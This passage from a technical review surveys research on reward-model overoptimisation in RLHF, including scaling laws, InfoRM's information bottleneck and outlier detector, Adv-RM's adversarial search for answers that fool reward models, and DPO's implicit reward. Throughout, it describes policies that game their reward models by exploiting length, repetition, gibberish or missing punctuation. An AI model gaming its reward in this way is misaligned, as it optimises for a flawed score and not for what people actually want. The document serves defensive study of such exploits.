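The numbers a and b depend on the reward model and its data. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1 when d is 2 (about 150 samples) and returns to zero when d is 4 (about 24 million samples). Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n gain using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

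Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

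Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall in the gold score. If the model's score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in the model's score would be real on average. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the model's score, but it would never drop. The fall must come from another kind of error, such as one that grows as answers become less like the training data.

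Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K, they find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) ).

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about any others. If rewards are independent and normally distributed, the best of m answers exceeds the average by about √(2 ln m) standard deviations. The gain therefore grows very slowly with more data. If it is proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons raise it by about 40%. The formula also implies that developers should let the policy drift further only as the logarithm of the amount of data grows.

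Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. With noisy labels, the plain logarithm fitted that model slightly better. The evidence for the square root is stronger for the larger reward models. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy. The theory explains the ceiling on the gold score but not why further optimisation can lower the score, because it assumes a reward model that gives each answer its exact expected gold score given the comparisons, and optimising such a score further can never lower the expected gold score.

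Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, argues that people's limited capacity to judge and express what they want sets a harder limit. Suppose a person wants one of 1,024 equally likely things, and the feedback carries at most 4 bits about which one. Identifying it takes 10 bits, and Cao's bound implies that any system will be wrong at least half the time. Training on more labels from other cases does not lower this minimum error rate. The minimum can be lower when many labels concern the same question, because their information can add up.

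### InfoRM: a bottleneck for comparisons

A reward model may overrate answers because it relies on accidental features. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove these features with an information bottleneck like the one Peng and colleagues had put into discriminators. A language model maps the prompt and answer to a noisy encoding s, and a small network g converts s into a reward.

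For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, training maximises

log σ( g(s_w) − g(s_l) ) − β × ( KL_w + KL_l ).

Here σ is the logistic function, so the first term is the log of the Bradley-Terry probability of the person's choice. KL_w and KL_l are VAIL's upper bound on information, applied to each answer's encoding. VAIL adjusts β to meet an information budget, whereas developers choose InfoRM's β.

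Miao and colleagues say they aim to discard only the information about the text that is irrelevant to the preference. But like VAIL's bottleneck, theirs can keep a feature that happens to predict the label well. Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of comparisons. Length takes one number to encode, while checking an answer's facts takes far more information and may predict the choice only slightly better. A strong bottleneck could then keep length and discard the information needed to check the facts.

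Miao and colleagues tested the bottleneck in a simulation with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In one version of the data, they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people. The gold score fell late in training with an ordinary reward model, especially with the noisy labels, but kept rising with InfoRM. InfoRM also performed better than the ordinary model when the policy trained on prompts from a different collection.

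### Outliers, a penalty and a detector

Miao and colleagues noticed that overoptimised answers lay far from the starting model's answers in InfoRM's encoding. One likely reason is that training pulls the encodings of familiar answers into a compact cloud but does not constrain the encodings of unfamiliar ones. A policy optimised for ever higher rewards can therefore produce answers whose encodings fall well outside the cloud. In an ordinary reward model's encoding, by contrast, outliers did not reliably correspond to bad answers.

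The 2024 paper used clusters of outliers as a warning sign. In the successor, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, turned the distance into a penalty. They collect the starting model's answers, calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their encodings, and measure each new answer's Mahalanobis distance:

distance(s) = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) ).

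This measures distance in standard deviations, so a shift of 1 counts as 1 in a direction where the encodings have a standard deviation of 1, and as 10 where it is 0.1. The policy then trains on the reward minus γ times the distance. Unlike the usual KL penalty, this penalty lets the policy change its wording freely as long as the encoding stays near the cloud.

The detector uses the same distance. If the starting model's encodings are normally distributed, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability that an answer from the starting model would be at least that far out. An answer counts as an outlier if this probability is below 1%. About 1% of the starting model's answers should be outliers, so a sharp rise in that share during training suggests overoptimisation, and developers can use it to decide when to stop.

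### How strong the evidence for InfoRM is

The successor tested four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers in both orders. The table shows results against policies trained on an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, the most common defence. The "helpful" prompts are ordinary requests, and the "harmless" ones test whether the model avoids doing harm.

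| Wins / losses (%), ties omitted | InfoRM, helpful | InfoRM, harmless | InfoRM with distance penalty, helpful | InfoRM with distance penalty, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 28.4 | 66.3 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1 / 12.1 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 71.2 / 6.9 | 42.1 / 18.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 / 9.1 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 76.1 / 8.8 | 45.2 / 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 64.8 / 11.3 | 33.9 / 27.1 |

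InfoRM won easily on helpful prompts. On harmless prompts, it lost more often than it won with two of the four models, which does not fit Miao and colleagues' statement that it consistently outperforms existing approaches. Adding the distance penalty corrected this, but InfoRM with an ordinary KL penalty came within 4 to 6 points of the distance-penalty version on harmless prompts. The distance penalty had a clearer advantage over KL on helpful prompts.

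The other baselines were WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, and three ways of combining an ensemble of reward models. InfoRM beat all of them on every model and dataset in the main comparison. But none of these baselines trains on adversarial examples or separates length from quality.

InfoRM also predicted human choices slightly better on unfamiliar data. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, its accuracy was 1.2 to 3.8 points higher than an ordinary reward model's. On familiar data, the two were mostly about equal.

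A policy can still exploit information that passes through the bottleneck. InfoRM's policies wrote shorter answers and refused fewer innocent requests, so the bottleneck weakened the influence of some accidental features. But their win rate on harmless prompts declined late in training, which Miao and colleagues attribute to residual reward hacking. The distance penalty reduced this, but it cannot detect an accidental feature that is already common in the starting model's answers. It may also penalise an excellent answer for being unusual.

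Another weakness is that GPT-4 both picked the winners and labelled which answers were hacked, using a list of known faults such as excessive caution and repetition. The link between outliers and hacking therefore depends on how well GPT-4 detects those faults. A new kind of exploit that also misled GPT-4 would count as an improvement. The 2024 simulation avoided this problem by using a gold model, but all its models were small.

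### Searching for answers that fool the reward model

Another approach is to find answers that the reward model overrates before the policy does. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a separate language model solely to write bad answers that score well, and use them to improve the reward model. GAIL and AIRL are also called adversarial, but they train a learner against a discriminator, and their aim is to produce the learner.

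The method, Adv-RM, uses a target reward model, R₁, and a second reward model, R₂, and rescales each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

1. **Search.** Reinforcement learning trains the adversary to maximise R₁ − λR₂, as long as R₁ rates its answer above the starting model's average for that prompt. With λ = 10, an answer that gets 1 from R₁ and −2 from R₂ earns 21, while one that gets 3 and 2 earns −17. The adversary therefore learns to write answers that R₁ accepts and R₂ strongly rejects.
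2. **Filter.** The researchers keep only answers on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
3. **Label.** They pair each one with an above-average answer from the starting model and mark the adversary's answer as worse, without asking anyone.
4. **Retrain.** They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch, and repeat. After two rounds, the search no longer finds successful attacks.

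The attacks worked on some of the best reward models of the time. Four annotators judged 50 pairs of answers per method, without knowing which method had produced which answer. An attack succeeded if the reward model gave the higher score to the answer that people considered worse.

| Successful attacks (%) | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 99 | 99 |
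| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79 | 76 | 82 |

The first reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the second to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. In the second row, Llama 405B recognised far fewer of the bad answers than people did. A language-model judge can therefore miss the same flaws as a reward model, which is a reason for caution about results that depend on such a judge, including InfoRM's.

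Retraining made the reward models harder to exploit. On real preference data, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. But the best policy reached during training was only slightly better, so the main benefit was that developers could train for longer without damage. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, which shows that such a benchmark is a poor predictor of what will happen under optimisation.

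The disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold score for ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 for the adversary's answers. Strong disagreement within an ensemble is therefore a good sign that an answer is bad, but penalising every small disagreement mostly adds noise.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses any error that all the reward models share. It also takes three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF, 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble one another. The automatic labels are also sometimes wrong, as human judges did not consider 17% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, or 21% of those on the largest model, worse than the alternative.

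Later work supports the general approach. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combined several kinds of adversarial training and found that the resulting policies drifted less from their starting model. When a language-model judge compared one of these policies with its starting model, it preferred the policy in 57.7% of comparisons and the starting model in 37.3%. Stronger adversarial training did not produce significantly better answers than medium-strength training.

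Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward model unchanged and instead imagine an adversary that alters its final layer. In their setting, the policy writes several answers to each prompt and becomes more likely to give those that score above the group's average. For each answer, they calculate the smallest change to the final layer that would move it to the other side of the average:

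radius = | score − average score | / ‖ h − average h ‖,

where h is the list of features that the final layer receives. They then multiply the answer's influence on training by 1 − ε/radius. With ε = 0.05, an answer that is 0.5 above the average and has features at a distance of 5 from the group's average has a radius of 0.1 and keeps half its influence. An answer with a radius below ε gets a negative weight, which reverses its effect.

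This method needs neither extra reward models nor the original comparisons. In tests with gold models, it had the highest win rate in most settings, ahead of other methods including an ensemble. Ono and colleagues discuss InfoRM but do not include it among their main baselines. Their method accounts for errors only in the final layer, so it may treat an answer's reward as reliable even when the answer's features are misleading.

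### The reward hidden in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It uses the fact that the best policy for a reward r with a KL penalty is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π_ref the starting model and Z(x) a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives

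r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The last term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so developers can put the log ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy on the comparisons directly. Afterwards, the log ratio serves as an implicit reward, which is high for answers that training has made more likely.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit and explicit reward models built from the same three language models and trained on the same comparisons. On held-out data from the same source, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments, about what chance would give. On data from other sources, it was more accurate in over 90%. Across five kinds of shift, the implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most. It did worse both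 when the prompts were new and when a different model had written the answers.

The difference also affected the policies. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with DPO, labelled its new answers with either the explicit or the implicit reward, and trained it again on those labels. After two rounds, the model trained with the explicit reward beat GPT-4 in 13.9% of comparisons and the one trained with the implicit reward did so in 11.1%, up from 10.1% before them. They ran this experiment on only one small model, and the largest model in their study had 7 billion parameters.

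DPO leaves out the reward model but still overoptimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 win rates replace the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

### Rewards from written demonstrations

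Some researchers have returned to inferring rewards from demonstrations, which for language models are expert answers. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) treats each token as an action and proves that, without discounting, ordinary supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of IRL. It then uses the fine-tuned model to compute a reward for each token, and uses those rewards for reinforcement learning. A reward for each token shows which parts of an answer to change, although the equivalence adds no information to the demonstrations.

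*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts AIRL to step-by-step reasoning. The same learned reward was used to train the policy, rank its finished answers and help locate errors in its reasoning.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, limit the reward to eight features that people can inspect. This hand-chosen bottleneck consists of helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, the answer's length, and its mix of topics. A simple discriminator uses these features, their squares and their products to learn to tell expert answers from the policy's own, and the policy is trained on log D, where D is the discriminator's output. Although the title refers to imitating humans, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations in the main experiments, one set for adults and one for children.

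| Win rate against the original 3-billion-parameter model, ties excluded | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Learned reward, no fine-tuning first | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Learned reward after fine-tuning | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| DPO after fine-tuning | 82.0% | – |
| Average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores after fine-tuning | 73.8% | – |

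The learned reward improved the fine-tuned model, while maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly made it worse, as judged by the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Learning how experts balance the features was therefore useful.

These win rates reflect the whole procedure more than the reward itself, because Wiliński and colleagues kept refitting the discriminator as the policy changed. They also used a fixed discriminator to pick the best of 16 answers from another model. Its choice beat a random alternative in 58.2% of decided comparisons, a modest gain that they attribute partly to how similar the 16 answers were. They acknowledge that a small set of features does not prevent overoptimisation, and their analysis found a shortcut based on answer length.

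To test "transfer", they ran the procedure on a model from another family and on another dataset. On the new model, the win rate rose from 50.1% with fine-tuning alone to 61.8%. But each run fitted its own discriminator, so this shows that the procedure works elsewhere and does not test whether a reward learned for one model or task can train another. The reasoning paper likewise uses one reward in three ways, which is easier than applying it to unfamiliar tasks.

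*IR³* repairs a language model by splitting a reconstructed reward into a part that reflects good answers and a part that reflects exploits. It then fine-tunes the model on the good part alone or subtracts a penalty for the other. One version automatically raises the penalty whenever exploitation exceeds a set limit, much as VAIL raises its penalty on information. All of these repairs depend on separating the two parts correctly, and an accidental feature that ends up in the good part would still be rewarded.
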